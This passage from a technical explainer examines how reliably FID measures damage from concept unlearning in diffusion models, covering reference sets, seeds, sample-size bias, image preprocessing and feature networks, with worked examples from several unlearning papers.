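These figures are only illustrative, because they come from averages over many edited models, and the square root of an average is not the average of the square roots. The unsafe-content model also inflates them. But the argument works for a single model too. After MACE removed Buzz Lightyear, the real-image FID was 12.737 and the original-model FID was 3.811. The square roots of these put the edited model 3.569 from the real photographs and 1.95 from the original model, which was itself 3.634 from the photographs. The edit moved the model by more than half the original's distance from the photographs, yet real-image FID improved slightly.

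ESD and SLD show that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Their original-model FIDs are almost equal, at 4.481 and 4.484, but their real-image FIDs are 14.174 and 16.198, so on average SLD's changes point further away from the photographs. The original-model scores alone would suggest that the two methods had done equally well, while the real-image scores alone would suggest that SLD had changed the model far more.

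### Why a lower real-image FID does not show better retention

An edit can lower real-image FID by shifting the generated images towards the photographs, as explained earlier for the mean term. If only the means differed, the Buzz Lightyear score would be the sum of the original model's score, the original-model FID and a term for the direction of the edit: $12.737 = 13.203 + 3.811 - 4.277$. The last term is negative because the edit moved the images partly towards the photographs. For example, if the original model's colours tend to be stronger than those in COCO photographs, an edit that dulls every picture could have this effect, even though users might well prefer the old pictures.

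In HUB, models edited with MACE usually have a lower real-image FID than the original model, which scores 13.203. All ten celebrity models score lower, averaging 12.975, as do nine of the ten style models and all ten character models. These 29 lower scores out of 30 are weaker evidence of a real improvement than they might seem, because every comparison uses the same original score. If the images sampled for that one run happened to raise it slightly, all 30 comparisons would be biased towards MACE.

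Other measures suggest that MACE harmed retention. Moon and colleagues scored images for the same COCO captions with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer for a prompt. The original model scores 0.172, and the MACE celebrity models average 0.010. The MACE models also draw concepts close to the target correctly in only 24.1 percent of images, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

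On celebrities, UCE's real-image FID of 13.706 is worse than MACE's, but its ImageReward score of 0.211 is higher than the unedited model's. MACE would rank above both UCE and the unedited model on real-image FID, but below both on ImageReward.

A low FID against real images can't establish retention, because the original model isn't part of the comparison. FID against the original model's images measures retention more directly. On celebrities it is 3.923 for MACE and 3.548 for UCE, which shows that both methods changed the images but not whether the changes were improvements.

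### The original model as the reference in recent papers

In *TILDE*, George and colleagues compute FID between the edited model's images and the original Stable Diffusion's images for the same prompts, using the evaluation script from UnlearnCanvas. They test about 60 concepts with 20 prompts each and generate eight images per prompt, or roughly 10,000 images for each edited model. They compute FID only on prompts for content that the model should keep.

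Averaged over artistic-style targets, their scores range from 6.8 for EDiff, another unlearning method, to 181.1 for MACE. HUB reports a much lower original-model FID for MACE on styles, 3.758, even though both papers edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 and include Van Gogh and Monet among the targets.

Differences in the prompts and the number of images can hardly explain a gap this large. In *TILDE*, the MACE style models drew the requested content for only about 1 percent of general prompts, so they had broken down almost completely. HUB's MACE models for the same two painters had not broken down like this. MACE must have been run differently in the two papers, so neither figure can be treated as a fixed property of the method.

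To isolate the effect of unlearning, the reference images have to come from the exact model that the researchers edited. *TILDE* names the original Stable Diffusion as the reference for FID, but its FADE tests start from the version trained further on UnlearnCanvas. If the style edits scored with FID also started from that version, the FID would include the effect of the extra training.

Papers don't always state the reference set this explicitly. In its description of the metrics, *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) says only that FID follows the UnlearnCanvas method, so readers have to look up that benchmark to interpret a score.

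Readers can sometimes infer the reference set from the scores. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin et al., 2026) tests unlearning on SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. It leaves the unedited model's FID blank and reports FIDs between 0.22 and 1.13 for ESD in the one-step setting. No current generator comes that close to real photographs, so the reference set must be the unedited model's images.

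ESD got these very low scores because its edit did almost nothing. A concept detector classified the target as absent from 17.2 percent of the edited model's images and 17.8 percent of the unedited model's. When the original model is the reference, a method that fails to change the model gets a nearly perfect FID.

### The same seeds or different seeds

Original-model FID also depends on whether the two models start from the same random noise. An unedited model scores 0 against itself when the prompts, seeds and settings are the same. If the seeds change, the model generates different images, so the means and covariances of the two sets differ slightly by chance and the FID is above 0.

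A simple calculation shows the size of the effect on the mean term. Take a feature with standard deviation $s$ in both sets, and let $r$ be the correlation between its values in the two models' images for the same prompt. If the edit has no effect on the true mean, the squared difference between the means of two sets of $n$ images is on average

$$\frac{2\,s^2\,(1 - r)}{n}$$

Using the same prompts produces some correlation, since two pictures of a bus share some features. Using the same seeds as well produces much more, because a lightly edited model tends to generate nearly the same image. Suppose that $s = 1$ for all 2,048 features and that each set has 1,000 images. Chance alone would then add about 2.05 to the score with different seeds and a correlation of 0.5, compared with about 0.20 with the same seeds and a correlation of 0.95. The covariance term adds further error.

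Seeds affect only this chance error. FID doesn't compare the two models' images one by one, so the score would still be 0 if an edited model produced the original model's images for the right captions but with the seeds swapped.

Using the same seeds for the original and edited models also helps when FID compares each model's images with real photographs. The two scores then contain similar chance errors, which partly cancel when researchers subtract one score from the other.

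Researchers who use different seeds can measure the chance error by running the original model twice and computing the FID between the two runs. If that gives 3.0, an edited model with a score of 3.2 has hardly changed. Without this baseline, they could mistake the same 3.2 for moderate damage.

Xiahou and colleagues probably used shared seeds for their ESD scores, since two independent sets of images would rarely agree to within 0.22. HUB is harder to judge because its score of 0.000 for the original model could be measured with shared seeds or true by definition. Concept Ablation's FIDs against the original model all lie between 3.395 and 3.444 for the ten characters, although Buzz Lightyear and Snoopy have little in common. Such uniform scores suggest a shared cause, which could be different seeds or some effect of training that doesn't depend on the target. If the cause is different seeds,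 chance also accounts for part of the distance of 2.14 between MACE and its original model.

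## How much do sample size, image processing and the feature network change the score?

Chance error raises FID on average, and it does so more when there are fewer images. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) compared CIFAR-10's training and test photographs. Both sets come from the same collection, so the true distance should be close to 0, but with 10,000 images from each, the FID was about 8.1.

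### Why few images raise the score

When two distributions are identical, their true FID is 0. The estimate cannot be negative, so any sampling error raises it above 0. In the one-feature formula, for instance, $(s_1 - s_2)^2$ is positive whether the sampled spread is too large or too small.

Most of the bias comes from the covariance term. Take $d$ uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1 in both distributions, and a reference set so large that its own error is negligible. With $n$ images from the edited model, the error in the mean adds $d/n$ to the score on average. For the covariance, measure the variance along each of the sample's own main axes. These variances should all be 1, but they scatter around 1 with an average squared error of about $d/n$. An axis with variance $v$ adds $(\sqrt{v} - 1)^2$, or roughly $(v-1)^2/4$, so all $d$ axes together add about

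$$d \times \frac{d}{4n} = \frac{d^2}{4n}$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the mean adds 0.04 to the bias and the covariance adds 21. The bias is much smaller for real Inception features because they are correlated and many of them vary little, but it also falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

With fewer than 2,049 images, the estimated covariance matrix also lacks full rank. The deviations of $n$ images from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n - 1$ dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional feature space. A thousand images span at most 999, which leaves at least 1,049 independent directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero, however much the model's output varies there. The formula still returns a number, so the user can't see the problem from the output.

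With 2,049 images, the covariance matrix can have full rank, but its 2.1 million distinct entries can still be inaccurate. In an experiment in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024), FID needed more than 2,000 samples to clearly separate synthetic images from real ImageNet photographs, while two other measures needed fewer.

### Why the bias differs between models

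The bias can change rankings because it differs between models. When the features have standard deviation $s_1$ in the reference set and $s_2$ in the edited model's images, the covariance part of the bias is about $s_1 s_2 d^2/(4n)$, so a model with more varied output gets a larger penalty.

Bińkowski and colleagues built an example in which this reverses a ranking. They used no images, only lists of 2,048 random numbers with the negative ones set to zero, which resemble Inception features fairly well. They could therefore calculate the true FID of two artificial generators:

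| | True FID | Estimate from 50,000 samples | Estimate from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 1,123.0 | 1,133.7 | 1,128.0 |
| Generator 2 | 1,114.8 | 1,136.2 | 1,126.4 |

Generator 2 is closer to the reference distribution, but it looks worse at 50,000 samples because its bias is 21.4, compared with 10.7 for generator 1 (the formula above predicts 10.6). The scores ranked the two generators incorrectly in all 100 trials at 50,000 samples and correctly in all 100 at 100,000. The true gap is less than 1 percent of either score, so the example is a reason for caution only when scores are close.

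Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found the same thing with real image generators. They separately trained two GANs of identical design, and which one had the lower FID depended on the number of images. They also computed FID 50 times for each of five GANs, using 50,000 images per run, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.04 to 0.06. Random variation was therefore small, but the standard deviation doesn't measure bias, which is the same in every run.

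The bias can also favour a model that has lost some variety. In another example from Bińkowski and colleagues, with a single normally distributed feature, a generator with slightly too little spread gets a better expected score than a perfect one. The effect is tiny with one feature but grows with the number of features. For 2,048 uncorrelated features and a very large reference set, the model with the best expected score has a spread about 2.6 percent too small at 10,000 images, and between 9 and 10 percent too small at 3,000.

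### KID and extrapolation

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the kernel Inception distance (KID) as a replacement. It uses the same Inception features but skips the means and covariance matrices. Instead, a function called a kernel scores the similarity of two images' feature vectors:

$$k(x, y) = \left(\frac{x \cdot y}{2048} + 1\right)^3$$

KID is the average similarity between pairs within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets:

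$$\mathrm{KID} = \underset{i \neq j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(x_i, x_j) + \underset{i \neq j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(y_i, y_j) - 2\, \underset{i,\,j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(x_i, y_j)$$

The condition $i \neq j$ removes the bias. Suppose the kernel were just the product $xy$ of a single feature. Averaging over all pairs, including each image with itself, would give the square of the sample mean, which overestimates the square of the true mean by $s^2/n$ on average. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this excess. KID can therefore be slightly negative when two sets are alike, and its errors average to zero. In the CIFAR-10 test, it was essentially 0 at 2,000 images, where the FID was still large. The cubic kernel also makes KID sensitive to skewness, which FID ignores.

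Bińkowski and colleagues prove that FID has no unbiased estimator, so nobody can repair it in the same way. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the images comes from one distribution and the rest from another. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ images is then a polynomial in $\alpha$. The true FID contains a standard deviation, which is the square root of an expression in $\alpha$. That root is generally not a polynomial, so the expected value can't equal the true FID for every $\alpha$.

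Chong and Forsyth get close by extrapolation. Since the bias is nearly proportional to $1/n$,

$$\mathrm{FID}_n \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{n}$$

where $K$ depends on the model. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, none below 5,000, and plot the scores against $1/n$. A straight line through the points, continued to $1/n = 0$, gives the score for infinitely many images. As a check, they used 50,000 images to predict the score at 100,000, and the predictions were accurate.

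The table's two estimates for each artificial generator are enough to try a rough version of the method. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first gives 1,122.3 for generator 1 and 1,116.6 for generator 2. Both results are within 2 points of the true values and rank the generators correctly. But the method corrects only for the limited number of generated images. If the reference set is also small, as it often is when the original model supplies it, researchers have to vary both sample sizes together.

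### One unedited model with scores of 13.24 and 37.35

Two unlearning papers report very different FIDs for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, using different sample sizes. Lyu and colleagues report 13.24 on 30,000 COCO captions. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make the model safer, reports 37.35 for the unedited model on 3,000 COCO captions.

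Bińkowski and colleagues compared real images with other real images, which gives a rough estimate of how much of this gap comes from sample size. If the true distance is 0, the whole score is bias. Their score of 8.1 for CIFAR-10 at 10,000 images then implies a $K$ of about 81,000. Held-out bedroom photographs scored 2.49 and celebrity faces 2.25, with roughly 25,000 images in each set, which implies a $K$ of about 62,000 and 56,000 respectively. With these values, going from 30,000 images to 3,000 would add between 17 and 24 points, compared with the actual gap of 24.11.

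Sample size could therefore explain most or all of the difference. The estimate is crude, because $K$ varies with the kind of image and the straight line becomes less accurate at 3,000. It also assumes that each score used as many photographs as generated images. Other settings may also differ. Kumar and colleagues generate images at 512 × 512 pixels with the DDIM sampler, 50 steps and a guidance strength of 7.5, and a different sampler or guidance strength would change the images. In another test, which appears to use nudity prompts instead of COCO captions, the same unedited model scores 90.91.

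So readers can't compare scores across these papers. Lyu and colleagues' SPM method scores 13.24 in their own paper, after removing Snoopy, and 38.05 in Kumar and colleagues' table, after removing nudity. Compared with the unedited model's score in the same paper, each result suggests almost no damage.

The eval-learn library compares 1,000 generated images with 1,000 COCO photographs by default. Its guide warns that scores from 50 images or fewer are "highly variable and not meaningful" and recommends at least 1,000 for serious use. It also treats a score above 50 as a sign of significant degradation. This threshold and the guide's typical range of 10 to 30 fit scores from tens of thousands of images much better than scores from 1,000. If the unedited model scores 37 with 3,000 captions, it could well score above 50 with 1,000, and a user would then wrongly conclude that editing had significantly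 degraded it.

### Resizing and file formats

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so larger images have to be shrunk first. Proper resizing computes each new pixel by averaging all the original pixels it covers. The standard resizing functions in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow instead use only a small, fixed number of nearby pixels. Fine details such as hair then turn into jagged noise, an effect called aliasing.

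Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of faces. They shrank the same real images from 1,024 pixels to 299 in two ways, then computed the FID between the two versions. Since the photographs were identical, the score should have been 0:

| Second resizing method, compared with bicubic resizing in the PIL library | FID between two copies of the same photographs | FID of StyleGAN2 faces against the photographs |
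|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Keeping single pixels without averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 |

In the last column, the photographs were always resized with PIL's bicubic method, and only the images from StyleGAN2, a face generator, were resized with the second method. This mismatch more than doubled the score. It can easily happen when researchers download statistics for the reference photographs and process their own images with different code.

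Using the same resizing method for both sets removes most of the discrepancy, but not all of it. With PyTorch's method on both sides, StyleGAN2 scored 2.75 instead of 2.98. On a small dataset of painted portraits, the score fell from 65.32 to 57.46. For pictures of dogs at 512 pixels, the usual output size of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell proportionally less, from 20.16 to 19.46. PyTorch's method gives lower scores probably because it destroys detail that differs between the two sets. Parmar and colleagues also found cases where the resizing method changed which model scored best.

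JPEG compression also changes the score, because it discards some image information. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at PIL's default quality of 75, the FID between these and the lossless PNG versions was about 21, even though the pictures look the same. The effect is weaker for larger images. Rounding the colours to whole numbers, which any ordinary image file requires, changed the score by less than 0.01.

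Compression can also improve a score. A StyleGAN2 model trained on JPEG photographs of churches scored 4.00 when its images were saved as PNGs and 3.48 when they were saved as JPEGs at quality 87. COCO's photographs are also JPEGs, so saving the original and edited models' images in different formats could make the edit appear to harm or improve image quality. Parmar and colleagues released a library, clean-fid, that standardizes the resizing method and supplies matching reference statistics.

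### What Inception features respond to

Even with unlimited images and perfect resizing, FID can detect only differences that change the Inception network's features. The network was trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of which is "person" or "face".

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) computed the statistics for 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and measured how strongly each region of the new image influenced the FID. The most influential regions usually lay outside the face and matched the ImageNet object the classifier predicted, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. For generated cats, which unlike faces have ImageNet classes, the influential regions matched the animal much better.

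Their next experiment tested whether FID can fall without any gain in quality. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to make the FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities, without changing the generator. On five datasets the FID fell by 42 to 72 percent, for example from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces, yet the pictures showed no clear improvement. The Fréchet distance computed from CLIP features fell by only 4 to 11 percent. KID was just as misleading as FID, as expected, since it uses the same features.

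No unlearning method selects its images like this, so the experiment shows how much selection can change FID rather than how large the error is in a typical paper. Even without that optimisation, matching how often each ImageNet class was the classifier's top guess lowered FID by about 10 percent. An edit that changes how often ties or washbasins appear in the background could therefore change the score even if no user would call the pictures better or worse.

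### Human judges and other feature networks

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared FID with human judgment in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants images from 41 generators trained on four datasets. In each trial, a participant saw one image and judged whether it was real or generated. A generator was rated more realistic the more often participants mistook its images for real ones.

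On three of the four datasets, people mistook images from diffusion models for real ones more often than images from any other type of model. On the fourth, which contained faces, diffusion models tied with GANs. But GANs often had the lower FID. Less variety in the diffusion models' images would have justified a higher FID, but the researchers checked and found that the images were not less varied.

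They then tried other networks in place of Inception. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, matched the human judgments most closely, and its features covered the layout of the whole picture as well as the main objects. Changing the distance formula made little difference, since with any given network the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically.

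Researchers disagree about whether CLIP should replace Inception as the feature network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list it among the viable alternatives for checking an FID result. In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP and FID's biased formula with a kernel distance. Stein and colleagues found CLIP less suitable than DINOv2 because it concentrates on a few main objects. DINOv2 has another advantage for unlearning, since most papers already report a CLIP score and a second measure built on CLIP may miss the same problems.

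The human study is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because participants judged realism, not whether a picture matched a prompt, and none of the 41 generators was an edited model. FID's tendency to underrate diffusion models matters less here, because the original and edited models are both diffusion models.

### What a fixed protocol cancels

Researchers who use FID to check an edit mostly care about the difference between the original model's score and the edited model's. If both models generate the same number of images from the same captions, and the same code processes them, many errors affect both scores equally and cancel. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that FID is dependable for following a single training run and that improvements from small changes in settings generally hold up, though they base this partly on conversations with people who have trained thousands of models.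 They doubt comparisons between models with sufficiently different designs or training methods. Comparing an original model with its edited version is a favourable case because the two have the same design, or nearly the same.

Chong and Forsyth reject the argument as far as sample size is concerned, because each model has its own $K$. For real-image FID, the difference between the edited model $E$ and the original $O$ is

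$$\left(\mathrm{FID}_E + \frac{K_E}{n}\right) - \left(\mathrm{FID}_O + \frac{K_O}{n}\right) = (\mathrm{FID}_E - \mathrm{FID}_O) + \frac{K_E - K_O}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_E$ and $\mathrm{FID}_O$ are the scores for infinitely many images. How serious the last term is depends on the edit. Suppose that $K_O$ is 80,000 and the edit changes it by 5 percent. The leftover error is then 0.13 at 30,000 images and 1.3 at 3,000. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, removing Snoopy with ESD raised the score from 13.24 to 13.68. A rise of 0.44 is probably real with 30,000 images, but with 3,000 it could be nothing but bias. Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare models at a fixed $n$ therefore seems too strict for large samples and lightly edited models, and about right for small ones.

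A fixed protocol doesn't reveal changes that the feature network misses. If an edit distorts faces in a way that barely changes the Inception features, the original and edited models will have nearly the same score. Using the same careless resizing for both models has a similar effect, because the scores can't reflect detail lost in the resizing.

Original-model FID gives only one score, so bias can't be cancelled by subtracting one score from another. For lightly edited models, using the same seeds for both models partly makes up for this, as explained earlier. Lyu and colleagues computed each single-concept score from only 800 images, ten for each of 80 prompt templates, yet SPM still scores 7.40 on pictures of legislators after removing Snoopy. Two independent sets of 800 images are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the seeds were presumably the same.

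This protection weakens as the pictures change. If an edit preserves quality but moves the legislator to the other side of the frame, the two sets become more like independent samples and the bias comes back. With few images, part of a high score may therefore be sampling error that only methods making smaller changes to the pictures avoid.

### Running the original model again with new seeds

Researchers can measure the bias directly by treating the original model as if it were an edited one:

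1. Generate the reference set with the original model and a first list of seeds.
2. Run the original model again on the same prompts with a second list of seeds, and compute the FID between the two sets. This is the score of a model with no damage.
3. Run the edited model with the second list of seeds and compute its FID against the same reference set.
4. Repeat with further lists of seeds to see how much both scores vary.

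The number of images, the resizing code and the file format have to stay the same throughout.

Comparisons between sets of real photographs suggest how high FID might be when unlearning has done no damage. With a $K$ between 56,000 and 81,000, two independent sets of 30,000 images would have an FID of about 1.9 to 2.7. HUB also uses 30,000 captions, so if it used different seeds for the original and edited models, more than half of Concept Ablation's average FID of 3.203 against the original model could be sampling error.

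The same runs also help interpret real-image FID. Comparing each of the original model's sets with the photographs gives a range of scores, and an edited model whose score falls within that range has shown no measurable change.

Subtracting the original model's score from the edited model's score corrects the bias only approximately, because the two models may have different values of $K$. An edited model that produces less varied images has a smaller bias than the original, so the subtraction removes too much and understates the damage. Extrapolating both scores to infinite samples avoids this problem but requires generating many more images.

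## When does a rise in FID reveal real damage?

Some edits raise FID by far more than sampling error could. Kumar and colleagues scored nine versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each edited to remove nudity, on 3,000 COCO captions:

| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.35 | 0.313 |
| UCE | 37.41 | 0.311 |
| SPM | 38.05 | 0.312 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 38.10 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 40.73 | 0.303 |
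| SafeDiffusion-R1, alternative reward | 48.50 | 0.312 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 52.28 | 0.311 |
| SalUn | 70.96 | 0.282 |
| Scissorhands | 172.88 | 0.223 |
| EraseDiff | 307.70 | 0.179 |

Except for the two versions of SafeDiffusion-R1, the paper's own method, every model with an FID above 40 also has a clearly lower CLIP score, and the score falls as FID rises. This is good evidence of real damage, because the CLIP score comes from a different network and measures how well each image matches its own caption. EraseDiff's FID rose by 270 points, which almost certainly means that most of its output changed, because a small share of damaged images barely affects FID.

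In Kumar and colleagues' examples, EraseDiff and Scissorhands often produce distorted images that lose the composition described in the prompt. ESD and Forget-Me-Not blur details and add unnatural textures. But these examples come from prompts for explicit content, so they don't show how the methods affected the ordinary scenes used to compute the FID scores.

Another experiment in the same paper does show damage on harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to avoid matching descriptions of nudity, without rewarding it for matching anything else. Its pictures were blurred, with collapsed colours and little recognisable structure. Its FID was 167.49, compared with 90.91 for the unedited model in that test.

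*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) reports an even more complete failure with gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the images to be forgotten. A small generator of handwritten digits then produced unrecognisable images, and its FID was large. A generator of faces produced plain white images, and its FID was undefined. The formula gives a finite score for identical images, $\|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(C_1)$, so the calculation probably failed because the model's output no longer consisted of valid numbers.

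### The same methods under another protocol

*VisualErase* (2026) also reports scores for four of these methods after nudity removal from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model scores 14.0 there instead of 37.35, so only the changes are worth comparing. The CLIP changes below are multiplied by 100:

| Method | FID change (original 37.35) | FID change (original 14.0) | CLIP change (original 31.3) | CLIP change (original 26.6) |
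|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | +0.06 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | +0.75 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| ESD | +3.38 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| SalUn | +33.61 | +17.1 | −3.1 | −2.9 |

SalUn roughly doubles the FID in both tests, so the evidence that it does damage doesn't come from a single protocol. The other three methods change FID less, and their changes are much less consistent between the tests, with two differing in sign. But the changes in CLIP score agree to within 0.2 for all four methods.

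ESD's FID suggests moderate damage in one test and a slight improvement in the other, though the two papers may have trained it differently. Its CLIP score falls by 1.0 in both, so the edit probably makes images follow their captions a little less well.

### What happens as the forgetting gets stronger

In *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually increase the strength of one method rather than comparing different methods. They start with a slow generator trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and train a fast one to imitate it without producing cars or trucks.

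During training, Leonov and colleagues mix the fast generator's images with real photographs of cars and trucks, then adjust the generator until the mixture resembles what the slow one learned. The photographs already supply the cars and trucks, so the generator does best by producing only the other eight classes. The forgetting weight is the share of the mixture that comes from the photographs. Cars and trucks are two of the ten classes, so the correct weight in theory is 0.2. They prove that at this weight the ideal generator produces only the remaining data.

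They tested two types of generator, one based on flow matching and one on score-based diffusion. For each setting, they computed FID between 50,000 generated images and the 40,000 training photographs of the remaining classes. A classifier counted the cars and trucks, which are added together here:

| Forgetting weight | Flow matching: FID | Flow matching: cars and trucks | Score-based: FID | Score-based: cars and trucks |
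|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.72 | 8.06% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 6.21 | 7.55% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 5.64 | 6.39% | 3.15 | 2.36% |
| 0.4 | 5.87 | 1.10% | 3.53 | 1.34% |
| 0.6 | 5.81 | 0.95% | 4.68 | 1.92% |
| 0.8 | 8.59 | 0.70% | 6.29 | 1.39% |
| 0.9 | Training failed | Training failed | 10.36 | 21.60% |

With flow matching, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 removes most of the remaining cars and trucks and adds only 0.17 to the FID. Raising it further to 0.8 adds another 2.78 but removes only a quarter of a percentage point more.

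The score-based generator gains little from any weight above 0.2. Its FID doubles as the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the share of its images classified as cars or trucks stays between about 1 and 2.5 percent. Some of those images may not show cars or trucks, since the classifier is only about 94 percent accurate.

At a weight of 0.9, both results get worse. FID rises to 10.36, and 21.60 percent of the images show cars or trucks, about the same as the 21.17 percent from the slow generator that had unlearned nothing. This may be because the photographs alone make the mixture 90 percent cars and trucks, so no output from the generator could make it resemble data with 20 percent.

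Only part of the FID of 10.36 reflects damage to the remaining classes. The reference set contains no cars or trucks, so producing them also raises the score. The same effect probably contributes to the flow-matching generator's slightly higher FIDs at 0.05 and 0.1. FID on the remaining classes therefore measures both image quality and incomplete forgetting whenever the generator can still produce the target unprompted.

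### Does training on generated images cause a false alarm?

SafeDiffusion-R1 raises the FID from 37.35 to 52.28 but barely changes the CLIP score. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to training on synthetic images, which do not match the COCO photographs in the reference set. They therefore interpret the higher FID as a sign that the distribution of images has shifted, not as a measure of visible quality.

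During reinforcement learning, the model generates 16 images for each prompt, a network trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the prompt is unsafe, the network scores the images against a version of the prompt shifted towards safe content. This training uses no photographs, so it doesn't correct the model if its images become less like them.

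This explanation is incomplete because the original model's images are also synthetic, and their mismatch with COCO is already part of its score of 37.35. A model that trained on those images and learned to reproduce them exactly would still score about 37.35. The extra 14.93 must come from something that changed the images during training, most likely the reward.

Other methods also use no photographs. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD to remove nudity using only the prompt "nudity", and UCE uses no training images. But in the test by Kumar and colleagues, ESD raised FID by only 3.38 and UCE by only 0.06.

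Kumar and colleagues' comparison of rewards allows a more direct check. All six trained models were trained on images they generated themselves, but their FIDs range from 91.84 to 167.49, compared with 90.91 for the unedited model. The smallest rise is less than 1 point, so training on generated images doesn't have to raise FID much. But the test is imperfect because it appears to use nudity prompts, for which successful forgetting should itself change FID. The model with the smallest rise had also forgotten little, with an average nudity score of 0.70 compared with 0.99 for the unedited model.

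*Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek, 2024) provides some support for the synthetic-image argument. The researchers had trained their own generator, so they could use either its real training images or generated ones to preserve the rest of the model. When they used generated images, ordinary diffusion training gave an FID 1.4 to 3.9 points higher than a method that kept the model's noise predictions close to the original's. Training on generated images can therefore raise FID, but the size of the increase depends on the training objective.

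Training on real images can lower FID. In Schioppa and colleagues' tests, EraseDiff continued to train on real images of the content to be kept, and its FID fell from the original model's 9.21 to between 8.3 and 9.0. They suggest that the real images caused the drop. FID measured against real images can therefore favour a method that trains on them over one that does not, even if neither harms the model. EraseDiff's FID was 307.70 in the nudity test, another sign that a method's FID varies between tests.

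Kumar and colleagues' explanation is therefore only partly convincing. The rise in FID reflects a real change in the images, but it is unclear whether people would find them worse. On GenEval, which tests whether objects, numbers and colours match the prompt, SafeDiffusion-R1 improves from 42.08 to 47.83 percent. Its training included thousands of similar prompts, but a version trained only on nudity prompts still reaches 44.12 percent. These results suggest the model follows prompts at least as well as before, but GenEval doesn't measure realism.

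*TRCE* (2025) avoids the mismatch with photographs by comparing 3,000 images from the edited model with the original model's images for all 30,000 COCO prompts. For SafeDiffusion-R1, such a score still wouldn't show whether the images looked worse, but human raters could judge that if they didn't know which model made each image.

### A forgotten class in the reference set

Perfect forgetting can also raise FID if the reference set still contains the target. The earlier example assumed that airplanes differ from the other classes by a squared distance of 100, and that the other classes have a standard deviation of 5 in that direction. A CIFAR-10 generator that had forgotten airplanes and drew the other nine classes perfectly scored 1.69 against a reference set with 10 percent airplanes. The difference in means contributed 1.00 and the difference in spread contributed 0.69.

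A generator that had forgotten nothing and drew all ten classes perfectly would score 0. Removing the airplanes from the reference set reverses the two scores:

| Generator | Reference set with airplanes | Reference set without airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten airplanes | 1.69 | 0 |
| Still draws airplanes in 10% of images | 0 | 1.69 |

The penalty grows quickly with the target's share of the data. At 20 percent, which is the combined share of cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, the same calculation would give a penalty of 5.97.

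A reference set that included the forgotten class, such as airplanes, would worsen the FID of even the ideal result, which Zheng, Tai and Yeh define in *Designing to Forget* (2026) as a model retrained without the unwanted data. Researchers therefore usually drop that class from the reference set. Leonov and colleagues remove 10,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, and *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) removes one class and keeps about 45,000.

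Changing the reference set also changes the baseline. Leonov and colleagues' fast score-based generator has an FID of 1.92 against all ten classes when it has forgotten nothing, and 3.15 against the remaining eight after forgetting cars and trucks. A fast generator distilled from a model retrained on only those eight classes has an FID of 2.82 against the same photographs. The unlearned generator is therefore only 0.33 above the ideal, even though FID rose by 1.23.

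Heng and Soh used a similar baseline, a model trained only on the nine classes to be kept, which scored 9.46. To their surprise, one setting of their method gave slightly better FIDs than the baselines, which should have been an upper limit on quality. An unlearned model can therefore score slightly better or slightly worse than a retrained one.

Even a cleaned reference set can produce a false alarm if unlearning changes how often the remaining classes appear. When Mandal and Gottwald removed the digit 1 from their generator, most of the 1s turned into 8s. If every airplane turned into a bird, birds would make up 20 percent of the images instead of the 11 percent in the nine-class reference set. Using the same squared distance and standard deviation for birds, the score would be about 1.04 even if every image were perfect. *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering* separately measures how evenly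 the images are spread over the remaining classes, which helps identify this cause.

### How large a rise matters?

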